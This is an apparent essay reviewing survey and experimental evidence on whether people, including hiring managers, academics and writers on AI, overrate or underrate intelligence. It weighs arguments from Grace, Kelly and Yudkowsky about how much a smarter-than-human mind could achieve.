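The most direct way to test whether people overrate intelligence is to ask them how strongly it is related to an outcome and compare their guesses with the measured correlation. If the correlation between IQ and income is 0.3 and most people guess 0.6, they overrate intelligence, at least as a route to high income. Few researchers have made this comparison. Most surveys instead ask people to rank intelligence against other qualities, or to say whether a statement about it is true, and those answers are harder to interpret.

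### Guesses about class and intelligence

*What Are Lay Theories of Social Class?* (Varnum, 2013) came close to the direct test. Varnum explained correlations to 100 people in the United States, then asked them to use a slider from −1 to 1 to show how strongly they thought social class was related to intelligence and seven other traits. He defined class as a combination of wealth, education, power and job prestige. Another 105 people did the same for personality traits. The table compares some of their average guesses with figures from earlier research and large American surveys.

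| Trait | Average guess of its correlation with class | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Well-being | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Health | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Openness to new ideas | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Of the five traits in the table, intelligence was the only one that people underrated. People thought conscientiousness mattered nearly as much as intelligence, although the measured link between conscientiousness and class is weak. *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* similarly calls it an exaggeration to suggest that personality generally predicts income and education better than IQ does.

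However, the measured figure for intelligence may be too high to compare fairly with people's guesses. It is the correlation between IQ and years of education, which is only one part of class as Varnum defined it. Wealth and power are probably less closely related to IQ than education is. If the correlation between IQ and class as a whole is nearer to 0.35, the guesses were about right.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. In a later group of 96 people, the average guess was 0.39 for intelligence but only −0.25 for "stupidity", although consistent guesses would have been about equally far from zero. Guesses also varied widely within the first group, where Varnum's statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 for intelligence. If those guesses followed a bell curve, nearly a third were above 0.55, so many people may have overrated intelligence even though the group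 as a whole did not.

Some of the disagreement may have come from people who found correlations confusing. Varnum therefore gave 114 other people the simpler task of rating the intelligence, health, well-being and other traits of typical members of eight occupations, such as doctors and taxi drivers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated people in high-status jobs as more intelligent than people in low-status ones, and this difference was more consistent than the difference in any other trait. People may therefore connect intelligence with status more closely than their slider answers suggested.

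Neither task shows what people think intelligence achieves. Someone might expect doctors to be cleverer than taxi drivers because medical schools select for intelligence, or because rich parents can pay for both a better education and a better start in a career. A more direct question would be how much more a person would earn, or how much better they would do their job, if they were more intelligent but otherwise the same.

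Rao claimed that clever people in particular overrate intelligence. Varnum did not test participants' intelligence but did ask about their education. In one group of 93, more educated people guessed a stronger negative correlation between class and stupidity. The group's average guess was only −0.21 and the measured correlation was −0.55, so stronger guesses were usually more accurate. In the other groups, more educated people did not tend to make higher guesses about intelligence.

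### What hiring managers believe

Many human resources managers choose whom to hire, so they have a practical reason to know what intelligence achieves. Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002), in *HR professionals' beliefs about effective human resource practices*, surveyed 959 of them and found that they trusted intelligence tests far less than the research of the time supported. Fisher, Risavy and colleagues (2021), in *Selection Myths*, put eight statements from that survey and two new ones to 453 people who worked in human resources in the United States and Canada. Four of the ten statements were about general mental ability.

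| Statement | Agreed in 2002 | Agreed in the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness predicts job performance better than intelligence | 72% | 55% |
| Companies that screen applicants for values perform better than those that screen for intelligence | 57% | 61% |
| Being very intelligent is a disadvantage in a low-skilled job | 46% | 31% |
| Emotional intelligence predicts job performance better than general mental ability | Not asked | 53% |

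The researchers counted all four statements as false, so most managers seemed to underrate intelligence, and a large minority thought it could do harm in simple jobs. Fisher and colleagues note that repeats of the 2002 survey in the Netherlands, Australia, Finland, South Korea and Spain had similar results. In their own survey, the number of correct answers was almost unrelated to how long people had worked in human resources. People who said they regularly checked whether their hiring methods worked did worse than others on seven of the ten statements.

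Dakin and Armstrong (1989), in *Predicting job performance*, asked personnel consultants in New Zealand how well various hiring methods work. The consultants' answers had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the methods had worked in research, so their beliefs were no better than random guesses. The consultants ranked tests of mental ability 11th out of 12, according to Jackson, Dewberry and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Practitioner Perceptions of Selection Methods*.

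Jackson and colleagues asked 476 people in Britain to rank 13 methods of choosing employees. Those with no relevant training put mental ability tests fourth, behind work experience, interviews and trying people out in the job. People with human resources qualifications put the tests third. Only occupational psychologists put them first, in line with research at the time.

These surveys are the main evidence that people underrate intelligence, but they have become less convincing as the research has changed. The managers' answers looked badly wrong compared with the 1998 estimate of how well mental ability predicts job performance, but less so compared with Sackett and colleagues' latest figure of 0.23, which is well below the one for structured interviews. On these figures, the British public was right to rank interviews above ability tests if people meant structured interviews, but the survey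 did not ask which kind they meant. The new figures show that intelligence has a much smaller lead over other qualities than researchers used to think, though they do not prove that conscientiousness matters more.

The design of the true-or-false surveys may also have made managers look more sceptical about intelligence than they were. Fisher and colleagues point out that every statement was false, so people who expected a mixture may have agreed with some of them. All four statements about mental ability played it down, so anyone who tended to agree would seem to underrate it. A fairer survey would also include statements that exaggerate intelligence, such as "The cleverest applicant nearly always becomes the best employee."

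A manager may also value intelligence but distrust intelligence tests. One who thinks a short test measures little more than test-taking skill will rank it low, but may still look for the cleverest candidate in an interview. The ranking surveys covered only hiring methods, so their results don't show whether managers who ranked tests low doubted the value of intelligence or just the tests.

Rankings also leave out how much people think each quality matters. Fisher and colleagues asked what percentage of the variation in job performance an employer can predict at the time of hiring. The average answer was 60 percent, whereas the best combination of tests in the older research predicted 42 percent. Suppose a manager attributes a quarter of that 60 percent to intelligence. Intelligence would then account for 15 percent of the variation, a correlation of about 0.39. A correlation of 0.23 accounts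 for about 5 percent. This manager could rank intelligence below conscientiousness and still overestimate its share of the variation by a factor of three.

### Talent, effort and brilliance

Some groups put much more weight on talent. In 2015, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and their colleagues published a survey that asked American academics in 30 fields whether becoming a top scholar in their field requires a special aptitude that can't be taught. Philosophers and mathematicians were among the most likely to agree. Fields that put more weight on this aptitude also had a smaller share of women among their new PhDs.

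Academics are closer than hiring managers to the clever people Rao had in mind. But the survey does not show that academics overrate intelligence, because it measured their beliefs without measuring how much ability contributes to success in each field. Mathematics may depend more on unusual ability than most subjects do. Studies of gifted children suggest that differences in ability still matter within the top 1 percent, so it is reasonable to think the best scholars are exceptionally able. To test whether mathematicians overrate ability, researchers could ask them to predict how much more successful the higher-scoring half of a group of PhD students will be, then follow the students' careers.

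The question about aptitude also combines two beliefs. A physicist who thinks that great physics requires intelligence, but that good teaching can develop it, would disagree with the statement. Another might agree because they think great physics requires a talent that has little to do with intelligence, such as an unusual ability to picture objects in space.

Teachers' opinions about talent and effort vary by subject too. The University of Kansas' *Survey gauges teachers' beliefs on intelligence, ability, effort* (2016) reports that more than 125 practising and trainee teachers thought ability mattered most in the arts and effort in the humanities. Philosophers, who also work in the humanities, were among the strongest believers in brilliance. Both groups could be right, since doing well in a school subject is very different from becoming one of its leading scholars. Neither survey compared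 the answers with measurements of how much ability or effort contributes, so neither can show whether people overrate one of them.

Surveys of general knowledge about intelligence have the same weakness. *Myths and misconceptions about intelligence* (2021) reports how 275 people rated 35 statements from a book by the psychologist Russell Warne, who regards them all as myths. Most participants thought that 18 of them were at least partly true. Warne and Jared Burton surveyed American teachers and other adults, and found that many of their beliefs conflicted with mainstream research. But some of the myths in Warne's book concern genes, schools or the fairness of tests. Someone can be wrong about these and still have a good idea of how much intelligence helps at work.

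### Overrating one's own intelligence

Many people are mistaken about how intelligent they are. *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence* (Heck, Simons and Chabris, 2018) analysed two surveys, one by telephone in 2009 and one online in 2011, that asked a total of 2,821 Americans whether they were more intelligent than the average person. After weighting to match the population by sex, age and race, 65 percent agreed, 23 percent disagreed and the rest did not know. IQ scores follow a bell curve, so only half of people can be above average. If everyone meant by intelligence what an IQ test measures, at least 15 percent of Americans were wrong.

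Some people who rated themselves above average in intelligence may have been judging the kind of thinking they value most. A person who is good with words and a person who is good with machines could each be above average by that standard. Others may have compared themselves with the people they usually meet instead of the whole population.

People with more education were more likely to say they were above average, so the answers had some basis. Among those with a degree, 73 percent said so, but tests suggest that the true figure is between 81 and 84 percent, so graduates slightly underestimated themselves. Among those without a degree, 55 percent said so by telephone and 62 percent online. The true figure for people whose education ended with high school is about 47 percent, but this is only a rough comparison because many of those without a degree had spent some time at college.

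Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask people to estimate their IQ and then measure it. In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of 41 studies that put the correlation between the two at 0.33. At that correlation, if one person gives a higher estimate than another, there is about a 61 percent chance that the first person also scores higher. According to *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence*, correlations rarely exceed 0.30 among students but are somewhat higher in the general population. This may be because students differ less in ability than the public does.

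Self-estimates also reflect how people feel about themselves in general. In *Correlates of Self-Estimated Intelligence*, Furnham and Grover (2020) gave 475 adults ten general knowledge questions as a short test of ability. Men and women scored the same, but on average men estimated their IQ at 107 and women at 101. The correlation between self-estimates and test scores was 0.30. People who thought they were intelligent also tended to think they were healthy and good-looking.

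Low scorers seem to overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The usual explanation is that they lack the ability to see their own mistakes, but the pattern can appear even if low and high scorers are equally poor judges of themselves. Suppose people estimate their IQ at 107 on average, and their estimates vary as much as the real scores and have a 0.33 correlation with them. People with an IQ of 70 will then estimate 97 on average, 27 points too high, while people with an IQ of 130 will estimate 117 on average, 13 points too low.

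Hofer and colleagues tested 281 people, mostly university students, using methods that allow for this problem. They found some evidence of a real Dunning–Kruger effect for verbal intelligence, but none for general, numerical or spatial intelligence. Participants estimated their general IQ at 109 on average, which was not an overestimate given their test scores.

The 65 percent figure measures how intelligent people think they are, not what they think intelligence achieves, so it does not show that people overrate intelligence. Evidence that people expect too much success for themselves would not show this either, because they might only be overestimating their own intelligence. Suppose ten extra IQ points add £3,000 a year to a person's salary, and a graduate knows this but overestimates her own IQ by 15 points. She will expect to earn £4,500 a year too much, even though she is right about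 how much IQ adds to salary.

To find out whether the two errors go together, researchers would have to ask the same people about both. The surveys Heck and colleagues used also asked about popular myths about memory, attention and the brain, but believing those myths would not show how much people think intelligence contributes to success.

People's errors about their own intelligence could lead them to underrate what intelligence achieves. Suppose IQ correlates 0.3 with income and 0.33 with self-estimated IQ, and self-estimates have no other connection with income. Self-estimated IQ would then correlate only about 0.1 with income. Someone who asked friends how clever they were and what they earned would see almost no connection, and might conclude that intelligence hardly matters.

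## Why people might overrate intelligence

Surveys have not shown that people in general overrate intelligence, and hiring managers may underrate it. Critics usually say that a narrower group overrates it, the clever people who write about AI. Nobody seems to have measured what these writers expect intelligence to achieve, so the critics rely on reasons why clever people would be likely to overrate it. Experiments support some of these reasons, but they don't replace a measurement of what the writers expect.

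### Prizing the traits one has

Rao thinks intelligence is one of a few traits, along with strength, cunning and beauty, that tempt people who have them to see the whole world in those terms. He jokes that he is good at drawing two-by-two diagrams but doesn't worry that somebody will discover one that destroys the world. He also thinks the people who discuss a society's future tend to be those who do well in it. If they assume the conditions that favour them will last, they may imagine a future that belongs to a more extreme version of themselves.

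In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the fallacy that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have written and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and a living cell takes days, months or years to show a result. Simulations run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out. His argument is close to Amdahl's law, and it is stronger for subjects that depend on experiments than for mathematics, where an AI could prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture without running any.

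Kelly explains belief in thinkism in a bracketed remark, saying that it appeals to "a lot of guys who like to think". He offers no evidence for this, but his argument about experiments does not depend on it. Other critics blame schooling. Schools mark children on written reasoning for a decade or more, and those who do well may wrongly conclude, without any vanity, that the rest of the world rewards it in the same way.

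### Experiments on self-serving theories of success

Psychologists have tested whether people value the traits they happen to have. In 1987, Ziva Kunda asked people how much various attributes had contributed to the success of someone's marriage. They tended to give more credit to attributes they shared, such as being the youngest child or having a mother with a job. Kunda (1990) reports a similar pattern for academic success, but only among people who wanted that success for themselves.

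Students who hope to go to law or medical school may use themselves as a model out of wishful thinking, but they may also simply be good students with sound reasons for doing so. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, tried to separate these explanations by randomly assigning which people would have a motive to flatter themselves.

In their first experiment, 16 students expected to play a therapist in front of others and another 16 expected only to watch. All 32 read about a successful therapist called Beth and rated how much each of six characteristics had helped her, including her height, her good verbal test score and her college grades. The students who expected to play a therapist rated the characteristics they shared with Beth about half a standard deviation higher than those they did not share. The observers showed no such preference.

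In the second experiment, 24 students took a word-puzzle test. The researchers told them it measured a fixed intellectual ability and would soon be part of the entrance exams for graduate, law and medical schools. Some received an easy version and others a very hard one. The students then rated how various attributes had affected the marriage of someone who had stayed married for 25 years. Those who had failed the test rated their own attributes two thirds of a standard deviation above the others, compared with a tenth of a standard deviation for those who had succeeded. In a third experiment, with 20 students, those who had failed also gave higher ratings to strangers whose personalities resembled their own.

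These experiments are small, and the main comparisons in the second and third only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A slightly different answer from one student could have made either result non-significant.

If the results are right, they fit Rao's account less well than they first appear to. Rao describes people who are winning easily and feel special, but the students who had just done well on an intellectual test were the ones who did not favour their own attributes. The experiments suggest that clever people would be most tempted to overrate cleverness when they feel under threat, as a gifted researcher might after losing a job to a more charming rival.

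The tendency can also have a reasonable basis, which Story and Dunning (1998) later examined in *The More Rational Side of Self-Serving Prototypes*. An engineer who has solved many problems by careful analysis has learned that analysis works on such problems, but would be mistaken to assume that it works equally well on problems unlike those engineers usually meet.

Kunda describes a study more closely related to intelligence. Undergraduates with strong verbal and weak mathematical skills thought better of prospective students with the same pattern, while those who were better at maths than at words preferred applicants like themselves. IQ tests measure both skills, so the study shows that the students favoured their own kind of mental ability, but not that they overrated mental ability as a whole.

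People can also flatter themselves by defining a trait in a way that suits them. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people are more likely to consider themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, such as sensitivity, than on traits with a clear meaning (*Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, 2012, a reprint of research from 1989). The effect shrank when the researchers told people which definition to use. Some of the 65 percent of Americans who consider themselves above average in intelligence may have reached that view by choosing a favorable definition.

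A loose definition of intelligence could also lead to mistakes in arguments about AI. Suppose a programmer thinks of intelligence as the kind of reasoning programmers do. He then hears it defined as the ability to find good ways of reaching goals, agrees that this ability must be extremely useful, and concludes that a machine with superb programming skills would be good at winning elections. Each step sounds plausible, but he has switched from the broad definition back to his own narrower one.

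According to Kunda, people believe what they want to believe only as far as they can find reasons for it. When researchers persuaded students that social skills mattered more in business than practical ones, or the reverse, the students changed their opinions of their own skills to match, but the largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. A bias of that size could sway a close judgement about AI, but it would not easily persuade someone of an intelligence explosion if they had found the arguments for one weak.

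Some evidence links the value people place on intelligence to how they like to see themselves. Jonason (2020), in *Look how smart I am!*, distinguishes between narcissism that seeks admiration and narcissism that treats other people as rivals. Among the 211 people studied, those who scored high on admiration-seeking saw intelligence as an important way to become popular. Those who scored high on rivalry thought it affected social status but mattered little in personal relationships. This study, too, measured how useful people thought intelligence was, without checking whether they were right.

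Nobody seems to have tested any of this on people who think about AI. A researcher could ask AI forecasters to name their greatest strengths, then have them estimate how much mathematical ability, persistence and charm each add to a measurable outcome, such as a new company's revenue. If those who named mathematics overestimated its effect and the others did not, that would be some direct evidence for Rao's view.

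### Credit for shared knowledge

People may also credit an individual's mind with abilities that come from other people. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists objections to the argument that AI could destroy humanity, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average modern American. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Grace accepts that much of Bob's power comes from intelligence, but says very little of that intelligence is his own. The rest belonged to people who lived between Alice and Bob, who passed on their discoveries and found better ways of working together.

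Grace thinks that people who imagine a machine slightly smarter than a person often expect it to have slightly better technology than ours, and miss that technology is the work of a whole society. Someone twice as clever as anybody else earns more and can buy a larger share of the medicines that everyone else uses, but does not get medicines that are twice as good.

Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Suppose one member of such a project could do the work of a thousand others. The project would have the equivalent of 100,999 workers instead of 100,000, and if it would otherwise have taken three years, it would finish about eleven days early.

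That calculation assumes that work adds up, which is true of digging a tunnel but not of every intellectual problem. Grace points out in a note that if the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to a certain difficulty, a society full of them can't solve harder ones either. A machine slightly better than the best of them could then solve a problem that all of humanity could not. The new method for multiplying matrices, which came after decades of slow human progress, may be an example. How much a better mind achieves therefore depends on whether a project lacks labour or a difficult idea.

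Grace also doubts that her argument means people are safe from competition with AI. An AI can read much of what humanity has written, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using that knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Some knowledge is harder to get from books, such as the habits people pick up from colleagues or the design decisions built into a factory. What an AI can do will also depend on whether people let it own property, sign contracts or hold a job. Her argument is a reason to place less value on a single better mind, but it may also be a reason to place more value on many minds that share everything they learn.

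Psychologists have found that people tend to give individuals too much credit. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* describes a tendency to explain what people do by their personal qualities and neglect their situation, most strongly in individualistic countries. In 1977, Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz showed how this can affect judgements of knowledge. They had some students write hard general knowledge questions for others to answer. The questioners could ask about any obscure subject they knew, so the contestants did badly. The contestants rated the questioners as far more knowledgeable than themselves, even though the researchers had assigned the roles at random.

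People may make the same mistake about an inventor who had a good laboratory and a century of earlier work to build on. The experiment supports Grace's suspicion that people neglect a successful person's circumstances. But it doesn't show that they credit intelligence instead, since they may as easily credit hard work or courage.

### Simple rules and complicated forecasts

Forecasting offers a more direct comparison, because a forecast eventually turns out to be right or wrong. In 2015, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones. They counted a method as simple if the people using the forecast could easily understand it. The balance of the evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average.

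Complex methods can predict worse than simple ones because they fit random variation as well as real patterns. Suppose a bakery sells 98, 103, 99 and 104 pies in four successive weeks. The average, 101, is a sensible forecast for the fifth week. A cubic curve, which can bend twice, passes exactly through all four figures, but it predicts sales of 136 because it extends the random rises and falls.

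Green and Armstrong had argued for simple methods before, and other reviewers might have chosen different comparisons. Complex methods have also had some clear successes since. In a 2020 competition to forecast sales at Walmart, the winning entry used machine learning and was more than 20 percent more accurate than the best standard method it competed against. It was trained on tens of thousands of related sales records, and with that much data it is easier to tell a pattern from chance than with four weeks of pie sales.

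Using a complex method also doesn't make a forecaster intelligent. Someone who understood the bakery's figures would use the average, just as an intelligent bird would know when to leave a bush. The review is evidence that people use elaborate analysis where it doesn't help, but they may have reasons other than believing in it. Green and Armstrong suggest that journals prefer complicated papers and that clients find forecasts they can't follow reassuring. A consultant might sell a complicated method while knowing that a simple rule would be enough.

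### Fund managers and the cost of research

Investment funds seem to be an even clearer example of clever people doing worse than a simple rule. An active fund pays analysts to choose which shares to buy, while an index fund buys a little of everything in a market. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compares the two, found that 65 percent of active funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in 2024, and about nine in ten did worse over 15 years.

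Most of this result would hold no matter how clever the managers were. All investors together own the whole market, and index funds hold shares in the same proportions as the market, so the combined holdings of active investors must match the market too. If the market returns 7 percent, active investors earn 7 percent on average before costs, because one investor's gain over the market is another's loss. If they pay 0.7 percent in fees, they keep 6.3 percent, while an index investor who pays 0.05 percent keeps 6.95 percent. After 30 years, £10,000 would grow to about £62,500 in the average active fund and £75,000 in the index fund.

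Making every manager twice as intelligent would not change these averages. The managers are like the two firms that both paid for an improvement and ended up evenly matched. Fund results measure contests between skilled rivals, so they are little evidence of how much intelligence helps with a disease or an engineering problem, which does not get harder when more clever people work on it. Grace also treats such contests as a special case.

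Research into companies has a use beyond the contest, because it helps to keep share prices close to what the shares are worth. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't reflect all information if information costs money. If they did, investors would earn nothing from research and would stop paying for it. Prices would then drift away from what the shares are worth until research became profitable again. The market can settle only when prices are wrong by enough for investors to cover the cost of their research.

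For example, suppose that funds can earn a total of £100 million a year by finding mistakes in share prices, and that proper research costs each fund £2 million a year. If the funds that do the research share the gains equally, 50 funds would break even. A fifty-first would spend £2 million to earn £1.96 million. But if only one fund did the research, it could earn up to £100 million for the same £2 million. The total benefit of intelligence in a market can therefore be large even when the marginal benefit of hiring another analyst is less than the cost.

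A fund's returns after fees also show only what its investors keep. If a manager beats the market by 1 percent before fees and charges 1 percent, her investors do no better than the market, but her analysis has paid for itself, and she has received the gain as her fee.

Investors provide the better evidence of overrating. Active funds as a group will lose to index funds after costs, so people who pay for an active fund without a special reason to trust its manager probably expect too much from analysis, though some may just be following an adviser or may never have looked at the fees. Many others have changed their minds. In the United States, index funds overtook active funds in total assets around the end of 2023. If investors did overrate analysis, a long public record of results seems to have helped correct them.

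### The case that people underrate intelligence

Yudkowsky thinks people underrate intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he argued that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a poor professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire executive with an IQ of 120. This comparison makes intelligence look like a modest advantage that matters less than confidence or social skill. He objected that those traits also depend on the brain, and that comparing two humans leaves out the much larger gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees.

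Comparing people with one another hides the effect of a trait that nearly all of them have. The tallest professional basketball players are not always the best, so someone who studied only professionals might conclude that height hardly matters. Yudkowsky thinks the gap in intelligence between the dullest person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human. If he is right, even perfect studies of IQ and income would provide very little evidence about what a mind well beyond the human range could do.

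The comparison between species also answers the objection that intelligence is no match for money or guns. Human ancestors had neither, and their teeth and claws were weaker than those of the animals they competed with. An observer at the time would have had little reason to expect that their descendants would build tanks. People beat lions by competing in ways that lions could not, rather than by becoming stronger than them. Today there are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees' survival in the wild depends largely on what people do with their forests.

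Grace replies that intelligence does not rank species by their power in any simple way, since elephants are much cleverer than gnats and do not rule over them. She also doubts that people are nearly identical in ability. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 rating points. Her rough figures for the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random run from 400 to 2,800, so the human range could be most of the scale. Computers took about 40 years to go from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, so the human range is not tiny, at least in chess.

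Grace's most important reply is that the gap between humans and other apes may include abilities that help with communication. If language allowed people to accumulate knowledge over generations, that knowledge would account for most of the difference between a modern human and a chimpanzee. Grace thinks Alice gained almost nothing from having much the same kind of brain as Bob.

A 2007 experiment with young children and apes supports part of this. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes. On tests of communicating and learning from others, they did about twice as well as either kind of ape. The human advantage at that age seems to be mainly the ability to learn from other people.

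Learning from other people is a mental ability, though, and culture does little for an animal that lacks it. In the 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and she never learned to speak. Human brains and human culture seem to be complements, since a Stone Age genius lacked the knowledge people have accumulated since, and Gua, who grew up around that knowledge, lacked the brain to make full use of it. Neither deserves all the credit, so Yudkowsky is right that comparing humans with chimpanzees reveals a huge benefit of intelligence that comparing people with each other cannot.

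It is unclear whether the next gain in intelligence would change as much as the step from ape to human did. A child who learns to read gains access to every book in the library. Learning to read twice as fast is useful, but it gives access to no new books. The step from ape to human may have been like learning to read, and an AI trained on human writing has already taken it. Further gains might bring steady improvements, or they might cross another threshold that people can imagine no better than chimpanzees could imagine writing. We cannot tell from the last step which of these is true, or what the next step would cost.

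### Motives on both sides

Even if clever people are biased in favour of intelligence, they could still be right about it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that house prices will rise next year, and an estate agent says that now is a good time to buy. If he would say this 95 percent of the time when prices were about to rise and 90 percent of the time when they were not, his advice should raise the estimate only to about 31 percent. His interest in making a sale is a good reason to ignore him, but it is no reason to expect prices to fall.

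Critics of intelligence can also have motives. Kunda describes an experiment in which Robert Wyer and Dieter Frey told some people that they had done well on an intelligence test and others that they had done badly, then gave them a report with arguments for and against such tests. Those told they had done badly judged intelligence tests less valid. They also remembered more of the arguments in favour of the tests, perhaps because they had been trying to refute them.

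Critics could feel this way without having failed a test. Kunda also cites research in which people who were outperformed by someone similar to them decided that the activity mattered less to them. A writer whose strength is judgement or experience might find it comforting to hear that cleverness is overrated, particularly as machines become cleverer.

In another experiment Kunda reviews, people took a test of social sensitivity and then all read the same two studies, one finding that the test was accurate and the other that it was not. Those who believed they had done well thought the favourable study was more convincing and better conducted than the others did, and they were more critical of the unfavourable one.
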